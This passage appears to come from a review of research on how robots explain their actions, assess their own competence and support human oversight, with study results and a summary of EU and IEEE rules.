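The reactive explanation helped much less than the proactive one, and it often misled people about the empty bin. The template produced sentences such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." This is true but suggests that there was a screw to detect. After the reactive explanation, 52% of participants mistakenly concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 27% after the proactive explanation and 5% after no explanation.

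Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 without an explanation, 4.08 with the reactive one and 4.47 with the proactive one. The midpoint is 4, so trust in even the proactive robot was only slightly above neutral. Of the 186 people, 127 preferred the proactive explanation, 49 the reactive one and 7 the bare announcement, while 3 answered "other".

The proactive robot spoke earlier and also gave a more informative reason, so we can't tell from the study which of these made the difference. A fourth version, in which the robot failed first and then said the bin was empty, would have separated the two effects, and it might have done just as well as the proactive robot. The timing ratings don't settle this, because participants seem to have judged timing partly by content. They rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate than that of the robot without an explanation (4.35 against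 3.76), even though both spoke at the same point.

Participants also watched videos of the robot instead of working beside it. None of them had to refill the bin, so the study doesn't show whether an early warning leads to quicker help. Every video ended in a real failure, so participants never experienced the false alarms that a robot predicting failures will sometimes give.

Another result suggests that a robot shouldn't always wait to be asked for an explanation, because someone who feels sure of the wrong cause has little reason to ask. People who heard no explanation rated their confidence in their answers at 5.21 out of 7 on average, although most of them were wrong about two of the three failures.

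### Explaining only what surprises people

A robot that explains everything soon becomes annoying. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 students and academics about when they would want an explanation from a kitchen robot. The participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read about the robot doing something unexpected. In one case, the user asks it to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

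Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30. If the statistical model coded the ratings as 1 to 5, its figures imply that about 42% of people would want an explanation at a rating of 1 (not at all surprised), 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.93 to 5.62, is probably too narrow because the analysis appears to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent, even though someone who likes explanations will tend to want one in every scenario.

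Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation for each action:

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| Key circumstances plus a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Naming a goal is one of the easiest explanations for a belief-desire-intention robot to give, but it scored almost as badly as repeating the action. This makes sense in the kitchen, where the user already knows the goal because they set it, but doesn't know that the dishwasher door is closed and that the robot can't open it with its hands full.

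Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, the first of which decides when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a particular user expects to come next. If the next action in its plan isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains every new sequence once, but designers can add obvious sequences in advance, such as opening a door and then going through it.

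The second algorithm chooses the content. It collects the conditions that led to the current plan and to the larger plans it belongs to, then finds the next action that will change one of them. In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the action that changes it is opening the door. The robot could then say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." (The printed formula uses only the conditions of the larger plans, which could leave out the closed door. The paper's text includes the current plan's conditions too.)

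The first algorithm assumes that a person who has heard an explanation once will never need it again. It also checks only pairs of actions, so it would miss a familiar pair in the wrong circumstances, such as going to a dishwasher to open it when it is already open. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms in a software prototype but haven't yet tested the explanations with users or on a physical robot.

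### Weighing an explanation against the interruption

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues treat the timing of an explanation as a trade-off. In their computer game, a player searches a maze for buried treasure while drones with unreliable detectors fly over it. The drones recommend a route and change it as new readings come in. A sudden change can look arbitrary, so the system may add a justification, which Luebbers and colleagues define as an explanation timed to a mismatch in expectations and meant to persuade.

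The system estimates how far its new recommendation departs from what the player has in mind. It can't observe the player's plan, so it assumes that the player still means to follow the last recommendation. It then calculates two quantities. *D* is the difference between the reward it expects from the new route and the reward the player expects from the old one. *T* measures how much the routes themselves differ:

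*T* = the sum of *δ*<sup>distance</sup> over every square that is on one route but not on both,

where "distance" is how far the square is from the player and *δ* is a number below 1, so nearby changes count for more. The value of a justification is

*V* = max(*αD*, *βT*, *γD* + *κT*),

where the designers set the four weights. The system gives a justification only if *V* is greater than the cost of interrupting the player, which the designers also set.

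Suppose *δ* is 0.8 and the new route replaces two squares, at distances 1 and 2, with two others at the same distances. Then *T* is 2 × (0.8 + 0.64), or 2.88. If the same change happens at distances 9 and 10, *T* is only about 0.48. With *β* at 1 and a cost of 1, the system would justify the nearby change, but it probably wouldn't justify the distant one unless the expected reward had changed a lot.

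Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated how useful a justification would be at various points. Their ratings averaged 2.34 out of 5 when the system justified all 21 moves, 2.74 when it gave five justifications at regular intervals, and 4.16 when it used the rule to choose five moments. Since the last two schedules had the same number of justifications, the rule's advantage over regular intervals came from choosing better moments. But the raters were few and expert, and they were watching someone else's game, so the study doesn't show that players do better with this timing.

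### Persuading people and informing them

Luebbers and colleagues then tested what a justification should contain. They recruited 104 people online and analysed the games of 91, who were split into five groups. Two groups saw the expected results of the old and new routes, one as the total number of treasures found and the other as the number of moves needed to find one. Two other groups saw the evidence behind the change, as a map of the probability of finding treasure in each place. One saw the whole map and the other saw only the two goal locations. The fifth group got no justifications.

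| | Expected results | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who saw expected results followed the advice more often and found more treasure, but they trusted the system less than people who saw the evidence. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who saw no justification. The trust figures come from the 80 players whose survey answers passed further checks.

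The study compared two formats as well as two kinds of content. It gave players the expected results as a sentence and the evidence as a map that switched between the old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds. Players may have taken longer with the map partly because they had to wait for it to change.

The drones in this game gave good advice, so following it helped. Luebbers and colleagues warn that a persuasive summary could lead people to accept bad advice, since it gives them little to question. They recommend showing expected results when the robot is likely to know better than the person, and evidence when the person is likely to know better. The second recommendation is sensible, but they didn't test it with a robot that gave poor advice.

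### Comparing the action with an alternative

People who ask "why did you do that?" often mean "why did you do that instead of what I expected?" Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, uses this comparison to shorten the answer. His example is an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. If someone asks why, the full answer contains six reasons:

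- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person instead asks why the robot took its own card and not a colleague's, the answer includes only two reasons: the robot had its own card and preferred to use it. The answer leaves out the reasons for choosing kitchen coffee, because the robot would have made that choice with either card.

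The agent's goals and plans form a tree, and the method finds the point where the action and the alternative branch apart. It keeps the reasons that affect the choice between them and drops those that lead to both. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, because the person would presumably have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. When the person doesn't name an alternative, the method combines the answers for every action the agent could have chosen instead.

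Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation was roughly the same length no matter how long the full one was.

A study tested the explanations on people using six written scenarios, three about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings.

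At the end, all the participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the other two. The scenario in which the robot flips a pancake offers a possible reason for the mixed results. The contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. It would not have helped a person who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff therefore suggests letting people name the alternative themselves.

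Contrastive explanations did produce more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. People who received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations when it makes this last comparison.)

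In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. If so, a robot that reads out its complete record could leave people less confident than one that gives no explanation.

The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weak. People who read them felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.041). If there were no real effect, six independent tests would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

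### Templates or a language model

A template can produce only sentences its author allowed for, so an engineer can check them in advance, but they may be clumsy, as in "pick screw". A language model writes more natural sentences and can handle questions nobody planned for, but it may add something false.

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) compared templates written by experts with text from a small language model for explaining what simulated marine robots were doing. They trained the model, Mistral-7B, on explanations that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of the robots' states. For each of three situations, 21 participants from the robotics industry and academia chose the explanation that best conveyed what the robot was doing. They chose the templates 70% of the time and the language model's text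 15% of the time. The rest of the time they mostly liked both.

The preference for templates is smaller than these figures suggest. Each situation offered two templates and only one generated explanation, so a random pick would have been a template two times out of three. On average, people chose each template about 35% of the time and the generated text 15% of the time. Current language models are also much more capable than the ones in this study, so the result is weak evidence of how their wording would compare.

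In a separate test, the same participants watched videos of the robots and answered multiple-choice questions about them. They got 76% right with causal explanations, 70% with contrastive ones and 60% with counterfactual ones. Causal explanations appeared as captions, but participants had to select questions to get the other two kinds, so the presentation differed along with the style. With causal explanations, participants answered every question about the robot's decisions correctly but did worst on questions about where things were. The researchers compared these scores with the 33% expected from guessing. A group that watched the videos without explanations would have been a better comparison, since people can learn a lot just by watching.

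*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) compared hand-written and machine-generated explanations of a robot's failures. In the study, 45 people recruited online had to identify what had gone wrong in 12 simulated office scenes and how to fix it. Both kinds of explanation described the context of the failure and the robot's recent actions. Explanations improved performance, and people did about as well with the generated ones as with the hand-written ones. But exclusions left only 12 to 15 people in each group, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the two kinds. The generator was also an older, more specialised kind of model than today's chat systems.

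A robot can combine the two approaches by having a conventional program choose the facts and a language model reword them. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ontology, a formal description of the things a robot deals with and how they relate. A longer account of this approach, *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), reports some unexpected results among the more detailed explanations, including one explanation that was unusually long and very hard to read. The researchers found these by reading the output. They advise anyone who uses the method to do the same for their own robot, but acknowledge that a study with users would be more thorough.

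### Which of these explanations came from metareasoning

The explanations in these studies drew on quite different information:

| Explanation | What it drew on | Metareasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| LeMasurier and colleagues, reactive | The step that failed | No |
| LeMasurier and colleagues, proactive | Checks on the plan's assumptions | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | The robot's beliefs and plans | No |
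| Luebbers and colleagues, expected results | A comparison of the old and new routes | In part |
| Luebbers and colleagues, evidence | Probabilities of finding treasure | No |
| Winikoff, contrastive | The options in the agent's plans | In part |
| Gavriilidis and colleagues, generated | A description of the robot's state | No |
| *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* | The failure and the actions before it | No |

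The proactive robot provides the most direct evidence about metareasoning, because its explanations came from monitoring whether its plan could still work. But the benefit may come from naming the cause, and a robot that learned from a weight sensor that the bin was empty could say the same sentence without examining its own plan.

Winikoff's method compares an action with its alternatives, but it doesn't always identify the agent's reason for choosing it. If several options were available, the method infers that the agent preferred the one it took. This is correct for an agent that ranks its options. But an agent that picked one at random would still report a preference, and participants who found that explanation helpful would have no way of telling that it was a post hoc rationalisation.

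Explanations can also help people when they are produced without access to the robot's reasoning. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that fits a simple model to an agent's observed behaviour and uses a language model to explain the result. Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations than without them. Because the explanations were based on the simple model and not on the agent's own reasoning, this finding shows only that they are useful for predicting what the agent will do.

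None of the studies in the table tested the explanations that depend most on metareasoning, which report how close a choice was, how likely the robot was to succeed, or why it stopped planning. The findings about surprise and length may well apply to these explanations too, but a person might respond differently to "I wasn't sure" than to "the dishwasher is closed".

### One message, worded badly and then well

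Suppose a robot like the one in the gearbox study arrives at the screw bin, and its assumption checker finds no screws in the camera image. It tries three times to pick one up anyway, then tells the worker beside it:

"I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw. I believe the caddy is at the caddy station. My goal is to complete the kit."

The worker hears this only after the robot has wasted three attempts, and may conclude that the bin is full and the camera is faulty. The last two sentences are true but have nothing to do with the problem. A better message would come as soon as the check failed:

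"I can't see any screws in the bin, so I've stopped before reaching for one. If it's empty, please refill it. If not, please check that nothing is blocking my camera."

"The bin is empty" would be shorter, but the robot has established only that it can't see any screws.

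## Using the explanations in human oversight

An overseer is responsible for a robot without controlling each of its movements. For example, a supervisor in a campus office might oversee a robot that carries parcels between buildings. She has to decide whether to give it a delivery and whether to step in during the delivery, and if the parcel doesn't arrive, she has to work out what went wrong. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) uses the verbs "predict", "estimate" and "measure" for a robot's proficiency self-assessment, which roughly correspond to before, during and after the delivery.

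| Moment | Explanation that helps | What the overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The robot's estimate of success and what it depends on | Send the robot, change the task or do the job herself |
| During the task | A change in that estimate, or the reason for a request | Take over, approve an action, clear the way or leave the robot alone |
| Afterwards | A record of what the robot believed, considered and reported | Repair the fault, change the robot's permissions or change her own practice |

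Israelsen and colleagues point out that explanations of why a robot prefers one route usually presuppose that the robot can do the task, so they do little to help with the first decision.

### Deciding whether to delegate

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's estimate of its own success helps people decide when to rely on it. In the study, 155 people recruited online had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

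Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task, and could change their minds at any time. They started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move, so 30 manual moves lost them as many points as aborting.

In some tasks the robot gave no report of its confidence. In others it began with a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", using one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the robot based the label on 100 simulated runs, using the outcome score from Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. For others, it picked the label at random. The researchers also varied how well the robots drove. Some followed a good policy throughout, while others moved at random about half the time.

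Fewer tasks ended in a crater when the robot gave an informed report than when it gave none (*p* < 0.0001). Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, which is a sensible response to a warning. The *p*-value is probably too small, because the analysis treats the 904 tasks as independent even though each participant did several.

To measure delegation, the researchers used the control proportion,

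(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves),

which runs from −1 if the person did all the driving to 1 if the robot did. With 15 moves by the robot and 5 by the person, it is 0.5. People drove significantly more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence than when it reported good or very good confidence. However, they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

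The reports had little effect on trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was significant (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25). *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which appears to describe the same study, lists increased trust among the results, so that claim warrants caution. Good driving raised trust far more than any report did.

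We can't tell how much of the benefit came from self-assessment. Participants couldn't see the craters ahead, so a report of bad confidence also revealed that the ground was dangerous, and a plain terrain warning might have worked just as well. As the paper describes them, the simulations behind the informed reports assumed good driving even for robots that moved at random half the time, so those robots were presumably overconfident.

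Israelsen's 2019 thesis found that self-confidence reports improved trust and performance in a supervision task. Conlon and colleagues describe those results as promising but preliminary.

### How a robot learns when to ask

The robot can also help decide whether to delegate. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses both an action and how much to involve a human in it. The planner combines a model of the task, a list of the autonomy levels people permit in each situation, and a model of how the person is likely to respond.

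The main example has four levels of autonomy. At level 0, a person performs the action. At level 1, the robot asks first, and the person approves or refuses. At level 2, the robot acts while a person watches and either overrides it or does nothing. At level 3, the robot acts alone.

Suppose the parcel robot reaches a closed door. The supervisor has approved 90% of its requests to open green doors and 10% of its requests to open red ones. To keep the sums simple, suppose she refuses or overrides only when the robot would get stuck. The costs, in points, are:

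- 10 if she opens the door herself
- 3 for the robot to ask, plus 10 if she refuses and has to open it
- 6 for her to watch the robot, plus 5 if she overrides it
- 1 for the robot to try alone, plus 20 if someone has to free it

The expected costs are then:

| Level | Green door | Red door |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the person opens it | 10 | 10 |
| 1: the robot asks first | 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 |
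| 2: the person watches | 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 | 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 |
| 3: the robot acts alone | 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 |

If the supervisor permits only levels 0 and 1 at doors, the robot should ask for her approval at a green door and have her open a red one. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of approval, *p*, is above 30%, since 3 + 10(1 − *p*) is then less than 10.

Acting alone would carry an even lower penalty at green doors, but the robot can't give itself permission to do so. Basich and colleagues use "gated exploration", which requires a robot to get a person's consent before trying a level it isn't yet allowed to use. The robot explores only neighbouring levels and favours those with lower estimated penalties. At the green door, it would choose between levels 0 and 2 with weights of e<sup>−10</sup> and e<sup>−6.5</sup>, so it would propose level 2 about 97% of the time.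 It could propose level 3 only after working at level 2.

Basich and colleagues prove that such a robot will eventually settle on the most efficient level in every situation. The proof assumes that the robot meets each situation often enough, and that the person responds consistently and is willing to permit every level on the way.

In one simulation, a delivery robot repeated the same trip across a campus with crossings and doors. On the first trip, it asked a person to approve 45.8% of its actions and performed 41.7% alone. By the 25th trip, it performed half its actions under supervision. By the 150th, it performed 87.5% alone and left the rest to the person. It needed about 275 responses from the person to get there.

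In another simulation, a car had to cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It learned from fewer than 60 responses to do this without supervision. On a real road, so few responses would reveal very little about rare accidents. Basich and colleagues left tests with people to future work.

One definition of a robot's competence is the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person actually responds, so competence depends on both the robot and the person. A capable robot will keep asking for help if its supervisor underestimates it. A supervisor who approves requests out of habit is more worrying, because the robot learns to expect approval and the supervisor may then grant it more freedom than it can handle.

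### What the robot could say about why it asked

At the green door, the robot could say, "I'm not allowed to open doors without asking. You've approved nine out of ten requests at green doors, so I expected you to agree. If you usually refused, I'd have asked you to open it." The supervisor can then decide whether the rule is still necessary.

The robot asked because of its permissions and its prediction of her answer. "I asked because I wasn't sure I could open it" sounds more natural, but it would be a post hoc rationalisation.

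A robot may also ask because it can't make sense of earlier answers. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. The robot's model doesn't include door size, so when it receives approval at half of all closed doors and refusal at the other half, the answers look random.

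Their method flags a situation when the robot can't predict any response with enough confidence. If the designers require 80% confidence, for example, an even split between approval and refusal gives only 50%. The robot then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approvals from the refusals. In a simulated delivery task, this led to better predictions and lower costs than the original method.

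A robot could use the same check to explain its request: "You've approved half of my requests at doors like this one, and I can't tell which doors you'll approve." The supervisor could answer that she refuses the heavy ones, which might save the robot a long search. Her answer would be even more useful if the robot couldn't sense a door's weight, because the method can add only features that the robot's sensors already provide.

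### Deciding whether to step in

A robot's estimate of its chances of success can go out of date after it sets off, for instance if someone leaves a box in its path. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) therefore have the robot reassess its chances when something unexpected happens. They tried this in simulation and on a real robot.

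Every second, the robot calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. Suppose its model predicts that it will be 10 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 0.32 if the robot is at 9 metres and about 0.046 if it is at 8 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, only the 8-metre reading triggers a full reassessment, in which the robot simulates the rest of the task ten times and reports its new confidence.

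On the real robot, the index averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags on its path, 0.60 when it didn't, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way.

They then ran ten demonstrations in which a box appeared in front of the robot. The robot stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it round the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. This is how such reports should work, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations don't show what other people would do.

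In 2023, Conlon and colleagues predicted that this kind of report would help operators decide when to rely on a robot and reduce their workload. The project page for *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people did other tasks while working with a live robot that updated its predictions, but it gives no results.

### Announcing a fault before the next failure

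A supervisor can do more when a robot reports a specific limit than when it reports a general drop in confidence. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law et al., 2024) describes a Fetch robot that infers a fault from one failed action and works out which other actions the fault will affect.

The robot stores a set of success rates for its actions under each of several conditions, such as normal operation and a jammed gripper. It compares its latest results with these sets and adopts the one that fits best. For example, if its gripper closes 99% of the time in normal operation and 2% of the time when jammed, one failure to close is 98 times as likely with a jam as without one.

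In a demonstration, the researchers secretly fitted a piece of plastic that stopped a robot's gripper from closing. Before the robot discovered this, it estimated its chance of grabbing a gearbox top at 0.99. After failing to grasp a screw, it lowered that estimate to 0, although it hadn't tried to grab the gearbox top since the jam. When someone then told it to pick up a caddy, it replied, "I don't think I can pick up, but I can scoop the caddy."

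Twenty people watched videos of five versions of the robot, all with a jammed gripper, and rated their trust in each on a seven-point scale.

| Robot's response to "pick up the caddy" | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| A: fails and says nothing about it | 2.33 |
| B: fails, then says it can't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| C: fails, then says its gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
| D: says beforehand that it can't, then scoops when told to | 4.01 |
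| E: says beforehand that it can't, proposes scooping and does it | 4.53 |

Participants trusted robots C, D and E significantly more than A and B, with no significant differences among C, D and E. D and E also lifted the caddy, so their scores don't show the effect of an early warning alone. B and C both failed, but only C named the cause, so comparing them better isolates the effect of explaining a failure.

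Participants ranked robot E first for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding. Robot D may be better for an overseer, though, because E starts scooping without waiting for an answer. That doesn't matter with an empty caddy, but a supervisor might want to forbid it if the caddy held something fragile. The study measured what people liked and didn't test whether they made better decisions about when to step in.

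### Finding out afterwards

After a failure, the supervisor needs the record of what the robot believed and reported at the time. If the parcel robot gets stuck at a heavy door, a log of levels and responses can show whether it acted alone, had her approval or was under her supervision. If she approved the action after the robot reported very good confidence, engineers should examine the robot's model. If she ignored a warning, the remedy may be better training or a clearer message.

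One failure doesn't prove that the robot's estimate was wrong. The supervisor also needs the reports from successful trips to check the robot's calibration. A robot that reported a 90% chance of success before each of 50 deliveries and failed 15 times was almost certainly overconfident.

A robot can often identify the step that failed but not the cause. After failing to grasp a screw, the Fetch robot explained, "I cannot fetch the screw because grasping does not grasp." Someone still had to look at the gripper to find the plastic that caused the failure. The robot's explanation is also only one piece of evidence, and an investigator can test it by rerunning the decision without the reason the robot cited.

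### How self-reports can fail an overseer

People may rely on a robot's report whether or not it is right, as many did in the grid experiment. A partial remedy is to show the robot's record beside its claim, for example, "I'm 90% sure, but I succeeded in only 12 of my last 20 deliveries when I was this sure." Supervisors could also practise with robots that sometimes give wrong reports. Neither remedy has support from the studies above. Participants in the video study never saw the robot give a false warning.

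Frequent reports are also a problem, especially for someone watching several robots. Event-triggered reporting reduces the number of messages, but the designers have to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the robot assesses itself only once, before it starts, and with a threshold of 1 it does so at practically every step. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might need a sensitive setting, while a food delivery robot might need a less sensitive one to avoid delays. Competence-aware systems count the person's effort as a cost, which discourages needless questions, but a fixed cost doesn't reflect how busy the person is at that moment.

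A good explanation can also come too late. In simulation, the surprise check took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment took about 46 seconds on average. That is too long to wait when a robot is heading for a pedestrian, so the robot should stop first, as it did in the demonstrations, and explain afterwards. It could also send a short alert, such as "I'm not where I expected to be", as soon as the check fails, and follow it with the new estimate.

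The hardest problem is a robot whose model of itself is wrong, because it will report high confidence and give the overseer no reason to look. In another demonstration, Thierauf and colleagues cut the power to the robot's motors. When someone asked for its chance of approaching a screw, it answered 1.0. It lowered its estimates only after trying and failing to move.

Comparing predictions with observations catches some of these errors, but a robot that tracks only its position will notice that it has stopped and not that it has dropped a parcel. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich add a second model that judges whether the first model's estimate is likely to be right. On a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task with a robot arm, the second model separated successes from failures very well, even when the first did much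 worse. However, a second model that learns from past trials may also miss a fault that never occurred in them. The overseer therefore still needs evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's self-assessment, such as a separate camera or regular inspections, and a stop button that works whatever the robot reports.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

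These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one is for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Which date applies to a robot, if either does, depends on its use and on the product laws that cover it.

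The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves and that work at varying levels of autonomy must tell their operators in an understandable way what they are going to do and why. Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, have a supervisory function that alerts a supervisor to present or impending dangers that require intervention. For some software-based safety systems, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

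IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 3 requires a brief explanation of the system's latest action on request. Level 4 adds answers about what the system would do in a hypothetical situation, and level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

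None of these rules requires metareasoning. A manufacturer could describe a robot's limits in a manual based on test results, and a robot could use a behaviour tree to report what it is about to do and which condition led to it. A fixed distance sensor could raise an alarm about a pedestrian. Metareasoning would be most useful where a robot's limits change during use, because a supervisor can't learn from a manual that the gripper jammed five minutes ago. But IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, so a post hoc rationalisation would not meet that definition, however convincing.
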